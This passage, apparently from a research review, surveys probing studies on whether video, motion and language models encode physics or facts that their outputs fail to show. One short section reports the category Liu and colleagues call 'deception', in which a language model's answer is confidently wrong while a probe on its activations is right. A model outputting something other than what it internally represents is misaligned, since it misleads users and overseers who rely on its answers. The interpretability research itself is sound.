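Esmati and colleagues mostly asked instead whether a model's activations distinguish possible events from impossible ones. They used IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks that pair plausible videos with implausible ones. In an implausible video, an object might vanish behind a screen, change shape while hidden, or pass through another object.

To get activations for an existing video, they ran the model's sampler backwards. The models in this study, small versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, generate a video by moving from noise to data along a learned velocity field v, which has nothing to do with the velocity of objects. One step of generation is

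zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + Δt · v(zₖ, tₖ),

where zₖ is the compressed code at step k. Going backwards exactly would require v at the point zₖ, which is the unknown. Esmati and colleagues therefore evaluated v at the known point zₖ₊₁ and subtracted:

zₖ ≈ zₖ₊₁ − Δt · v(zₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₁).

The error in the recovered path shrinks in proportion to the step size. With 100 steps, running the recovered noise forward again reproduced the original video with minor artifacts. The researchers saved the activations along the way, averaged each layer's output over all tokens, and trained linear classifiers on 60% of the scenes.

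Halfway along the path, the classifiers on Wan labelled 81.27% of held-out videos correctly, averaged over its layers and both benchmarks. Classifiers on V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained to predict missing parts of a video in its own representation, scored 71.36%. On IntPhys 2, a harder successor with moving cameras, the classifiers on all models scored between about 55% and 68%. In a side experiment with simple animations of a thrown ball, probes also recovered the ball's initial velocity, with an R² of 0.88 in Wan and at least 0.99 in the other two.

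Esmati and colleagues conclude that the signal is absent from the clean compressed code and emerges inside the transformer, because baseline linear classifiers on the code scored 50%, which is chance. But the code must contain the information in some form, since the autoencoder can turn it back into a video in which a viewer can see the object vanish. Ghorbani later read plausibility from Wan's code after a single fixed nonlinear step.

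Other models score poorly on linear probes even though more flexible probes can recover information about physics from their activations. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compared several kinds of probe on video encoders and on LTX-Video. On the MVP benchmark, linear probes on the V-JEPA family reached 43–48%, small neural networks reached 72–88%, and probes that could attend to different moments reached more than 93%. LTX-Video followed the same pattern.

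Reducing the number of inversion steps from 100 to 20 only mildly degraded the reconstructed video, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.57. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical signal belongs to the exact path that the model would follow, and a more accurate solver at 20 steps recovered part of the signal. They also argue that adding random noise to a video, as the simulator studies do, takes the network off that path. However, diffusion models are trained on noised videos, and Kneifl and colleagues got very high scores with them. Coarse inversion may instead do badly because it produces codes that resemble neither the model's training data nor its own samples.

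### Tests of whether the models use the information

These three video studies also intervened on the activations, but only Kneifl and colleagues tried to set a physical variable to a chosen value and checked whether the generated video matched. They tested only one variable, whether a rolling ball goes left or right.

They could not use the high-scoring probes for this because those probes use activations averaged over tokens, and adding the same direction to every token distorted the video before it changed the motion. Instead, they fitted a probe to the full set of activations, with a separate weight vector for each token, and rotated each token's activation about a quarter of the way towards its vector. They did this at one layer during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps. For each model, they used 52 random seeds for which the ball normally rolls left, and an automatic tracker classified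 the ball's direction in each new video.

| Result in the generated video | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the right: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| No push, prompt asks for right: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push to the left: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push to the left: ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The push to the right worked more often than the prompt in every model, and the opposite push never sent the ball right, so the direction found by the probe does affect the motion. But the edit also seems to damage many videos. In the last row, a push to the left should leave a left-rolling ball alone, yet in Open-Sora the tracker could classify only a third of the videos as rolling left. In the rest, the motion was ambiguous or vertical, or the tracker could not follow the ball reliably. Kneifl and colleagues had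 no working edit for speed, momentum or gravity, so we know only that those variables can be decoded.

Jain and Wu removed information instead of replacing it. They fitted a linear regression to predict position, deleted the directions it used, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this until a new regression could barely predict position. This removed 23 to 50 of the 3,072 dimensions at a given layer. They then deleted those dimensions from every token and measured the change in the model's training loss, its error in predicting the denoising step.

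The loss rose by 0.602. Deleting equally many random dimensions raised it by 0.012, and deleting the main directions of variation, scaled to remove the same amount of variance, raised it by 0.023. The ordering was the same in all 100 clips, so the denoising computation clearly depends on these directions. It is less clear what it uses them for, because the loss covers the whole frame and Jain and Wu did not check whether the objects ended up in the wrong place. The deletion also removed any constant component along those directions, which the variance-matched control does not account for. If that component is large, the increase in loss may have little to do with position.

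Esmati and colleagues added random noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video. They then inverted the new video and applied the plausibility classifiers to it, to see how much more implausible it had become. The layers with the strongest effect were not the layers where plausibility was easiest to decode. In Wan, decoding worked best at block 22 of 30, while noise had the largest effect in blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX had a similar split, and LTX-Video was sensitive at both ends but less so in the middle. (The peak in decodability at intermediate depth matches what Joseph and colleagues found in video encoders.)

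Esmati and colleagues suggest that the models establish physical structure early and only later make it readable by a linear probe. We would also expect this split if early damage has more layers in which to spread. The noise did not target physics, so it may have disturbed texture and shape as much as motion, and a measure of general damage would help separate these effects. The outcome was also measured with a probe. A classifier trained on clean videos can give an unusual reading for a corrupted video that contains no impossible event, and no one independently checked the frames for such events.

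### Readings and outputs from the same run

The studies got their activations in three ways, which determine what a reading can tell us about the model's own videos.

| Study | Activations come from | Probe predicts | What the study measured in generated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The model's own generation | Depth and objects in the finished picture | The same pictures, which also supplied the labels |
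| Kneifl and colleagues | Noised simulator videos | The simulator's state | Rolling direction after an edit, in separate videos |
| Esmati and colleagues | Inverted benchmark videos | Whether the event is possible | Plausibility after added noise, according to the classifiers |
| Jain and Wu | Noised simulator videos | The simulator's state | Object paths, in separate examples |

A noised simulator video gives the network a degraded copy of the correct answer. If a probe then finds the ball's true path in the activations, the network can extract that path from poor evidence. This is a useful result about perception, based on exact labels from the simulator, and it helps locate the information in the network. It doesn't show what the activations would contain when the model starts from pure noise and has no true path to recover.

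Inversion has a similar limit. It brings the network closer to the states it would pass through if it generated the video, but the model didn't generate it. When a classifier detects a vanishing object in an inverted clip, the activations distinguish an impossible event already in the input. Esmati and colleagues don't show that the same signal is present when the model makes an object vanish in a video it generates. The evidence that models make such mistakes comes from other evaluations.

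Jain and Wu come closest to showing that a single model can encode physics in its activations and break it in its videos. When Wan 2.2 continued 100 test scenes from their first frames, the objects' paths missed the simulator's by an average of 2.64 times the distance the objects should have travelled, and by 5.30 times for objects in free fall. Some of these errors may be harmless, since a single frame and a short description don't fully determine what happens next. Fine-tuning on simulated videos cut the average error to 2.11 times that distance and raised the linear probe's R² for position from 0.709 to 0.785. But the probe scores come from noised simulator videos and the path errors from generated ones, so we can't tell whether the probe would have read the correct position when the generated video went wrong.

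To test whether a model's activations contain physics that its video breaks, a researcher would have to record the activations while the model generates the video, then compare the probe's reading with the same variable measured in the finished frames. For example, a model asked to continue a scene with a dropped ball might generate a video in which the ball hovers. If the probe reads a falling ball throughout, the activations may contain physics that the video breaks. If it reads a hovering ball, the activations agree with the video and there is no hidden knowledge to explain. The probe's training data would also need to include hovering balls, because a probe fitted only to simulations that obey physics might report a fall even when the activations represent a hovering ball.

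## Testing hidden knowledge against the model's own estimate

This test is easier to run on generated human movement than on generated video, because a text-to-motion model outputs the positions of a body's joints, and a short program can compute the physics from them without an object detector. In a single-author preprint, Ghorbani looked for hidden physical knowledge in three such models, aiming to use it to stop faulty samples early. Ghorbani recorded each model's activations while it generated motions, then compared probes on the activations with readouts of the model's clean-sample estimate at the same denoising step. With one exception, the comparison showed almost no hidden knowledge.

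### Models and motions

Two of the models are official checkpoints of MDM (Motion Diffusion Model), which turns a sentence into six seconds of movement, or 120 frames of 263 numbers each. Both have eight transformer layers and predict the clean motion directly. One denoises in 50 steps and the other in 1,000, but their training also differed, so comparing them does not isolate the number of steps. The third model, MotionDiffuse, predicts the noise, and its clean-motion estimate follows from

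x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ,

where xₜ is the noisy motion, ε̂ is the predicted noise, and ᾱₜ measures how much of the signal remains at step t. None of the models contains a physics simulator. They learned from motion capture, and their most visible faults are physical, such as bodies that hover and planted feet that slide.

The main data are 3,000 motions per model, from 250 prompts each sampled four times with each of three random seeds. Few of these motions contain jumps, so Ghorbani added 2,940 motions per model from 245 prompts about jumping, hopping, leaping and skipping. At six points in the denoising process, Ghorbani saved the output of every layer, the noisy input and the model's estimate. Each readout was tested on predicting a property of the finished motion for prompts outside its training data.

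### Physics computed from joints

A person standing still is balanced when the centre of mass is above the area supported by the feet. For a moving body, biomechanics researchers use the extrapolated centre of mass, which takes velocity into account:

extrapolated centre = c + ċ/ω₀, with ω₀ = √(g/h).

Here c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, ċ its velocity, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the centre of mass. If h is one metre, a walking speed of 1.2 m/s puts the point 38 cm ahead of the centre of mass. Dynamic balance is the distance from this point to the edge of the support area, positive when the point is inside the area and negative when it is outside. In one generated walk it varied between +9 cm and −90 cm, because people are routinely out of balance as they walk. Static balance leaves out the velocity term.

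A frame counts as flight when neither foot touches the floor and the knees, wrists and pelvis are at least 15 cm above it. An early version of the labels lacked the height condition and counted crawling as flight. If flight lasts at least 0.2 seconds, the program fits a parabola, a₀ + a₁t + a₂t², to the height of the centre of mass. The downward acceleration is −2a₂, which should be 9.81 m/s² for any unsupported body. Ghorbani labels the stretch as floating if the value is below 2 m/s², and otherwise uses the value as the fall rate.

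These labels are computed exactly from the joints, but the thresholds are matters of judgement. To check them, Ghorbani applied the same program to 1,801 clips of real motion capture, and it flagged only 0.09% of frames as floating. On ordinary captions, the 50-step MDM floated in 3.8–4.7% of frames and the 1,000-step MDM in 8.6–9.7%. Typically, a walking body hovers several centimetres above the floor for about half a second. When MDM's bodies fell, their median downward acceleration was close to correct, at 9.1 to 9.8 m/s².

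### Six readouts of the same motion

The table shows how well each readout predicted the final motion's dynamic balance when the 50-step MDM had completed 20% of denoising. The activations come from the last layer, which had the best linear score.

| Readout | Input | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | Balance computed from the estimate's joints, rescaled to fit | 0.783 |
| Linear probe | The estimate's 263 features | 0.723 |
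| Small neural network | The estimate's features and the physics labels computed from it | 0.878 |
| Linear probe | The layer's 512 activations | 0.838 |
| Small neural network | The layer's 512 activations | 0.829 |
| Small neural network | Everything from the estimate, plus the layer | 0.867 |

A standard probing study would compare the layer's linear probe (0.838) with the explicit label (0.783) or with a linear probe on the estimate (0.723). Either comparison suggests that the activations contain information about balance that the estimate doesn't yet show. The results look similar for flight, where the measure is AUC, the probability that a readout scores a random flight frame higher than a random frame without flight. The best layer's linear probe had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.876 for the explicit label and 0.935 for the linear probe on the estimate.

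But a small neural network could predict balance better from the estimate than from the layer. A linear probe on the estimate is at a disadvantage because finding which foot is in contact and how far a point lies from the edge of a region takes nonlinear steps. It is also being compared with a probe on the last layer, from which MDM computes its estimate by a linear map. (The sampler then mixes in a second prediction made without the text.) The layer's linear probe therefore had an advantage from the start, as the theory of usable information predicts.

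The explicit label has a different weakness early in denoising, when the estimate is close to an average of the motions that are still possible. The balance of this average motion may differ from the average balance of the possible motions. A trained readout can learn to correct for this difference, but the explicit label can only be rescaled.

### Tuning both sides equally

One fixed neural network might still suit one input better than the other. Ghorbani therefore pooled the three seeds and tuned each readout separately, choosing whichever of ridge regression and five neural-network configurations had the lowest error on held-out training prompts. The readout that received both the estimate and the layer could also fall back on the estimate alone, so that the extra inputs would not lower its score just by making it harder to fit.

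The next table gives the tuned scores 20% of the way through denoising. The last column shows the gain from adding the layer to the estimate, with a 95% interval from resampling the prompts.

| Target and model | Estimate | Layer | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance (R²), MDM 50-step | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 (−0.001 to 0.001) |
| Dynamic balance (R²), MDM 1,000-step | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 | −0.002 (−0.005 to 0.000) |
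| Dynamic balance (R²), MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0 (estimate kept every time) |
| Flight (AUC), MDM 50-step | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 (−0.008 to 0.000) |
| Fall rate in jumps (R²), MDM 50-step | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.077 (0.051 to 0.107) |
| Fall rate in jumps (R²), MDM 1,000-step | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 | 0.076 (0.053 to 0.096) |
| Fall rate in jumps (R²), MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 | 0.025 (0.003 to 0.047) |

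For balance and flight, the layer's apparent advantage disappears. Ghorbani also tried each of the other layers, and all eight together, and no single layer added more than 0.007. Conditional probing measures this gain, which is more informative than the difference between the two separate scores.

The estimate's readout received physics labels computed from the estimate, while the layer's readout received only activations. Without those labels, the estimate tied with the layer on MDM. This doesn't undermine the test, since anyone who has the estimate can compute the labels, but it shows that an output may need considerable processing before information can be read from it. When both sides were limited to linear readouts, adding the layer still gained up to 0.02 on MDM and 0.05 to 0.07 on MotionDiffuse.

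A readout might also score well just by recognising the prompt, because "jumps forward" leads to more flight than "stands still" in every sample. To remove this effect, Ghorbani subtracted each prompt's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what remained. In the first round, with a fixed network, the correlation for dynamic balance was 0.892 from the model's estimate, 0.867 from the layer and 0.889 from both. A stricter score subtracts the average over all 12 samples of a prompt at the same frame, so a readout gets no credit for learning that jumps tend to happen in the middle of the clip. On this score, too, adding the layer to the estimate gave zero gain for dynamic balance.

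A gain of zero is informative only if the method could have detected a real gain. As a positive control, Ghorbani took the part of the final balance that the estimate's readout had missed, mixed it with noise, and added it to the layer's activations along a random direction. The weakest signal should have raised R² by 0.005 if a readout used it linearly. The full procedure measured a larger gain, 0.013, because the tuned readouts could also use the signal nonlinearly.

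The control was less reassuring for flight and floating because the ordinary AUC was already near 0.97 and barely changed when the signal was four times as strong. The stricter score, within prompt and frame, detected planted signals at strengths of at least 0.005 for flight and 0.01 for floating. The evidence against hidden knowledge for these two targets therefore depends on the stricter score, and the test could have missed a gain below 0.01 for floating.

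Floating gave mixed results in the main data, where few prompts produce airborne bodies. For MotionDiffuse, adding the layer raised the AUC for distinguishing floating and falling from 0.940 to 0.966, but the layer alone did better, at 0.988. Only 50 prompts produced airborne stretches, which was probably too few to fit the combined readout well. Among the jump prompts, 235 produced airborne stretches, and the layer added nothing.

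Ghorbani did not preregister the analysis or correct the many intervals for multiple testing, and added the tuned readouts, the jump prompts and MotionDiffuse after seeing the first results. The balance result is still fairly secure because it holds on three models, across layers and on several scores.

### How the amount of data changes the ranking

In a pilot with 64 prompts, 12 of them held out for testing, the explicit label predicted dynamic balance better than the best layer did (R² of 0.832 against 0.814). In the larger study, the layer did better. The explicit label has only one feature, so its R² stayed at about 0.78 regardless of the number of training prompts. The layer's linear probe has 512 features, and its R² rose from 0.553 with 13 training prompts to 0.744 with 52, 0.798 with 100 and about 0.838 with the full training set. Changing only the amount of training data could therefore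 change which one scored higher.

The tuned readouts also needed data. With 25 training prompts, the explicit label beat both the estimate's readout (0.757) and the layer's (0.617). From 50 prompts on, the estimate's readout did best, but its lead over the layer's shrank from 0.060 at 100 prompts to 0.026 at 200, so the layer's might catch up with a much larger training set. Adding the layer to the estimate changed the score by at most 0.003 at every training size, which is better evidence than the estimate's lead that the layer adds no information about balance beyond the estimate.

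### The fall rate of jumps

The first results for gravity were hard to interpret because they combined two questions, whether a body falls and how fast it falls. In the main data, 76–83% of MDM's airborne frames belonged to floating stretches, so a readout could predict the fitted gravity fairly well just by telling floating bodies from falling ones. Ghorbani separated the two questions and used the jump prompts to predict the fall rate of falling bodies.

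Here the activations did add information. On the 50-step MDM, the layer raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428 when denoising was 20% complete. The fall rates had a standard deviation of 2.24 m/s², so the typical error fell from roughly 1.8 to 1.7 m/s². The effect is modest in absolute terms, but it survived every check on this model:

- The layer might have known only when the body would be in the air. But the estimate also showed an airborne body in 92% of the falling frames, and in those frames the layer still added 0.069.
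- A readout of a single frame might miss the shape of a jump. When a network received all 30 recorded frames, it still predicted the fall rate better from the layer (0.379) than from the estimate (0.297).
- The prompt might have revealed the answer. Giving the readout the model's encoding of the text did not reduce the layer's gain.
- The gain was nearly as large within prompt and frame, at 0.073, and it levelled off at about 100 training prompts.

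The layers had presumably extracted information from the noisy motion that the estimate did not yet show in a form that Ghorbani's readouts could use. This effect is real, but the standard comparison, between the layer's linear probe and the explicit label, exaggerates it. The probe beat the label by 0.222, about three times its gain over a well-tuned readout of the estimate.

The gain also fell to 0.043 at 40% of denoising, and by 60% no layer added more than 0.02. It has to disappear by the end, because the estimate then determines the final motion.

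Evidence from the other models is weaker. The 1,000-step MDM had almost the same overall gain (0.076), but its gain within prompt and frame was only 0.021. Its overall gain was also only about 0.02 until Ghorbani used the full training set. MotionDiffuse's gain was 0.025, with 0.022 in one refit and zero in another, and the interval within prompt and frame included zero. Noisier input doesn't explain MotionDiffuse's smaller gain. After 20% of its steps, its signal-to-noise ratio was 0.002, compared with MDM's 0.10, but at 60%, where its ratio was 0.24, the gain was only 0.007.

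### Stopping bad samples early

If a model's estimate already shows the fault, a developer can use it to stop bad samples without training a probe. Ghorbani tested a rule that stops a sample if the model's estimate shows any floating 20% of the way through denoising. For the 50-step MDM, 80% of the flagged samples would have floated in the final motion, and the rule flagged 59% of all floating samples. For the 1,000-step MDM, these figures were 82% and 47%.

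This saved little compute, because a developer can already finish every sample, check it, and try again if it floats, using little extra compute. Allowing at most two tries reduced the share of floating motions from 9.4% to 5.5% on the 50-step model, for only 9% more compute than generating each motion once. In simulations on the recorded samples, adding the early rule saved 3.4% to 9.9% of the compute at the same failure rate, and a trained probe on a layer saved 3.6% to 10.7%.

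Even a perfect detector could not have saved much. With at most two tries, the largest possible saving is

S = (1 − τ) · p / (1 + p),

where p is the average failure rate and τ is the cost of a stopped sample as a fraction of a full one. The developer always pays for the first try and pays for a second with probability p, so the average cost is 1 + p. A perfect detector saves 1 − τ on each failed first try. For the 50-step model, p is 0.094 and τ is 0.22, so the ceiling is 6.7%. The ceiling rises with the number of tries allowed. With at most five, it is 14.9% for this model and 22.5% for the 1,000-step one. Some prompts also fail almost every time. For example, MDM generates a person on a balance beam without the beam, so the person floats in nearly every sample.

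A system can save much more computation when it discards most of its samples anyway. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran five candidates per prompt for 20% of the denoising steps and used a probe to choose one to finish. This takes 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 of the computation needed to finish all five, a saving of 64%. A random choice would save just as much, so this figure is not evidence about the activations. The quality of the chosen images is better evidence for the probe. For Stable Diffusion 2, their average score on ImageReward, an automatic measure of human preference, rose from 0.49 to 1.59.

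### Plausibility in the clean video code

The same question about readouts arises at the input of a video model. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* attributed the plausibility signal in Wan to the diffusion transformer because a linear probe on the clean compressed code scored at chance. Ghorbani reanalysed the 360 videos in the IntPhys development set, which has two possible and two impossible versions of each of 90 scenarios. The earlier study's public software does not include its baseline, so Ghorbani reconstructed it by averaging the compressed code over time and space.

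Averaging over time gives the same result for two videos that contain the same frames in a different order, so it loses much of the evidence that an object vanished or jumped to another place. Keeping the time axis and a coarse 4 × 4 spatial grid did not help a linear readout, but taking the absolute change in each grid cell's code between consecutive frames did.

| Readout of the clean code | Single videos classified correctly | Pairs ranked correctly |
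|---|---|---|
| Average over time and space | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| Time and 4 × 4 grid | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| The same, plus signed changes | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Absolute changes in the grid | 61.8% | 77.9% |
| Time, grid and absolute changes | 62.1% | 79.6% |

Suppose a feature falls by 1 when an object vanishes and rises by 1 when an object appears from nowhere. A linear rule that treats the fall as a sign of an impossible event must treat the rise as a sign of a possible one. Taking the absolute value avoids this because the change is then 1 in both cases. The readout still has to learn where and when a change is suspicious, since choosing the video with the larger maximum change scored 50%.

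When labels were shuffled within scenarios, the best readout ranked 49.9% of pairs correctly on average, and none of the 1,000 shuffles matched its score with the real labels. The code therefore contains information about plausibility that linear probes miss. This removes the main evidence that the transformer created the signal, but the transformer may still make the signal much easier to read. The 81.27% reported for Wan's activations is a score for single videos across two benchmarks, so the closest comparison is with 62.1%, not with the 79.6% for pairs.

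### Five checks

Ghorbani recommends five checks before concluding that a generator contains knowledge that it does not show:

1. Read the model's clean-sample estimate with the same family of readouts as the activations, tuned in the same way. Report what each layer adds to the estimate, let the combined readout fall back on the estimate alone, and run a positive control on the score that supports the conclusion.
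2. Score samples within the same prompt or scene, and within the same frame where they share timing. Report how the result changes with the amount of training data.
3. Try simple fixed transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks a property.
4. Find out what makes the target vary. A gravity score may mostly measure whether a body floats.
5. For early stopping, compare the probe with a score of the decoded preview, and report how much a perfect detector would save.

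The first check is the most demanding, and recent studies of other generators do not meet it. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) trained a language model on about 2.5 million question–answer pairs to describe the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The language model answered more accurately than an off-the-shelf vision-language model that received the decoded clean estimate, especially early in denoising. But only the language model was trained for the task. A vision-language model trained on the same questions and the blurred decoded estimates might be as accurate.

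*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (Zhang, Leng et al., 2026) compared linear probes with a baseline for choosing among the 16 routes a planner proposed for each scene. The baseline chose the route whose preview after the first step was truly the best. The probes chose better final routes than the baseline in three of four settings. With the planner Alpamayo and one camera, the average distance from the recorded route was 3.09 m for the probe's choices, 3.41 m for the baseline's and 3.76 m for random ones. With four cameras, the baseline did better, averaging 1.45 m against the probe's 1.72 m. The true quality of a preview is not the best predictor of the final route's quality, because later steps may correct some errors and not others. A trained readout of the preview could learn which errors are likely to last.

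These comparisons show that activations can be easier to use than the estimate, though they do not establish hidden knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues also fine-tuned the image model until each reader gave a requested answer, such as "pencil" for the medium. Under the tightest limit on how much the image could change, training through the activation reader produced the requested attribute 41% of the time, compared with 16% through the vision-language model. An easy readout is useful for steering or monitoring even if a more elaborate readout of the estimate could recover the same information.

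Ghorbani's results also don't settle how much the layers of video models encode beyond the models' own estimates. The results come from two model designs trained on the same motion dataset, and both output joint positions almost directly. A video model's estimate is a compressed code, so recovering an object's motion from it takes a decoder and a tracker. The layers Ghorbani tested may also contain more than the readouts could extract. Ghorbani proposes repeating the test while a video model generates a falling object. The fall rate would be measured in the finished video, and the decoded preview would be the baseline.

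## Language and navigation models whose answers differ from their probes

Models that produce tokens are often easier to check than models that produce video. A street map or the rules of a game determine exactly which tokens may come next, so a researcher doesn't need a decoder or a tracker to judge the output. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time, but the routes the models generated implied a street map that could not exist.

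### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions and an end marker. Vafa and colleagues built three training sets: shortest routes, shortest routes with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and random walks.

They treat the map as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next token. Each state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

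Earlier work on board games supplied two tests. The next-token test checks whether the model's most likely next token is a legal move. The state probe is a linear probe that predicts the current state, here the intersection, from the model's last layer. The next-token test is weak because different states often allow the same next move. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs tall, played until the board is full, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

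### Compression and distinction

The new tests check further ahead in the sequence. A prefix is the sequence so far, and the model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in that continuation a probability above 0.01. For two prefixes s₁ and s₂, the model's boundary is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. The true boundary is defined the same way, except that the street map determines which continuations are accepted.

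The compression test uses two prefixes that lead to the same state. The map allows the same continuations after both, so the model's boundary should be empty. A pair scores 1 if the boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

The distinction test uses pairs of prefixes, s₁ and s₂, that lead to different states. Precision is the share of continuations in the model's boundary that the map also allows after s₁ and forbids after s₂. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.

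| Training data | Legal next turn | State probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The probe and the model's output map are both linear functions of the same last layer, but they can use different parts of it. Suppose some numbers in the layer encode the current corner and others encode the last few turns. The probe can learn to give the recent turns no weight, but if the output map still uses them, the model may give different options to two taxis at the same corner with the same destination. The probe's score shows that the corner is in the activations, but not whether the model gives the same options after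 every route to that corner, which is what compression measures.

The two scores are also on different scales. The probe's score rises with each prefix it classifies correctly, but a pair fails on compression if a single continuation has a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other. The training data may also explain some of the low scores. Shortest routes contain no legal but wasteful turns, and a model trained on them loses recall if it rejects such turns. In the noisy set, the route so far gives some information about which streets are slow, so even a perfect predictor might make different predictions after two routes to the same corner. These explanations apply less to the model trained on random walks, which still failed on compression half the time.

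Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from 6,400 of that model's routes. The map contained flyovers, and some streets labelled northwest ran east. They also reconstructed a map from true routes corrupted with random errors at the model's error rate. This second map was much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain the incoherence of the first.

They also replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. The shortest-route model produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with a 50% chance. The probe scores of 0.91 and 0.99 rank these two models correctly but give little indication of how much they differ after detours. Two Othello models also scored about equally on the older tests,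 but the one trained on synthetic games did well on compression and distinction and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

A model may also have the state in its activations without relying on it when it learns a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on small datasets whose labels depended only on the true state, then checked whether the models' predictions for new inputs also depended only on the state. They call this an "inductive bias probe", but it doesn't read activations. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. After it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its predictions fitted a different, nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems. Othello models fine-tuned to output the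 board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one, which suggests that they group boards by the moves that are legal next. These results show which features fine-tuning uses most readily, but a linear probe might still recover the full state from the original activations.

### Probes and answers to factual questions

No automaton defines the correct answers to factual questions, so researchers compare a probe's judgement with the probabilities the model gives to particular answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cognitive Dissonance* for two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Their query method picks whichever of two answers has the higher output probability. Their probe is a logistic regression on the last layer, trained to classify question–answer pairs as correct or incorrect. The table gives accuracy for GPT-J, in per cent.

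| Dataset | Query | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes–no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues sort the disagreements into three main types. In *confabulation*, the query is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In *heterogeneity*, the probe and the query do well on different questions, which explains why averaging them helps on SciQ. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the query confidently wrong. Only CREAK had many such cases, and the probe also made many errors there. The queries on CREAK were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could change the pattern substantially.

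Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probe's success to better calibration, meaning that predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, but they don't calculate how much of the success this explains. Overconfidence alone can't lower accuracy, because correcting it moves every probability towards 50% without changing the preferred answer. A constant bias towards "true" does lower accuracy. The probe also had the advantage of training examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs, the model's answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

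Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied free-form answers from four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. They trained linear probes to predict whether an answer was correct, and found that performance depended heavily on which token they probed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token to probe is the one at the end of "Hartford". For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, probing this token instead of the last one raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85, while the best score based on output probabilities reached 0.75. For Llama, the probe's lead over output probabilities was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79.

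### Hidden factual knowledge

Predicting that an answer is wrong doesn't require the right answer, since the activations may only encode uncertainty. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured whether a score ranks the candidate answers to the same question correctly:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The six candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. P(True), the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct, ranked five correctly. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

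The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had a language model grade the answers. In all 12 combinations of three models and four relations, the probe had a higher average K than any of three scores based on output probabilities. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

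Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as existing only if an internal score beats every possible score based on the output probabilities. They tested three such output scores without training any of them, but trained the probe on a separate set of about 2,000 questions. A readout of the three output scores, tuned as carefully as the probe, would be a stronger baseline. Such readouts closed most of the gap in Ghorbani's study of human movement.

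When a probe gives a better answer than the model, the model may have made poor use of information in its own output scores, or the error may be due to chance in sampling. The model may also output something other than what it represents, or the probe may have learned from its labels to detect something that correlates with truth.

### Poor use of the model's own scores

A researcher can test the first explanation by fitting a decision threshold to the model's output scores, using the same labelled examples that trained the probe. If this closes the gap, the information was already in the scores and the model's decision rule failed to use it.

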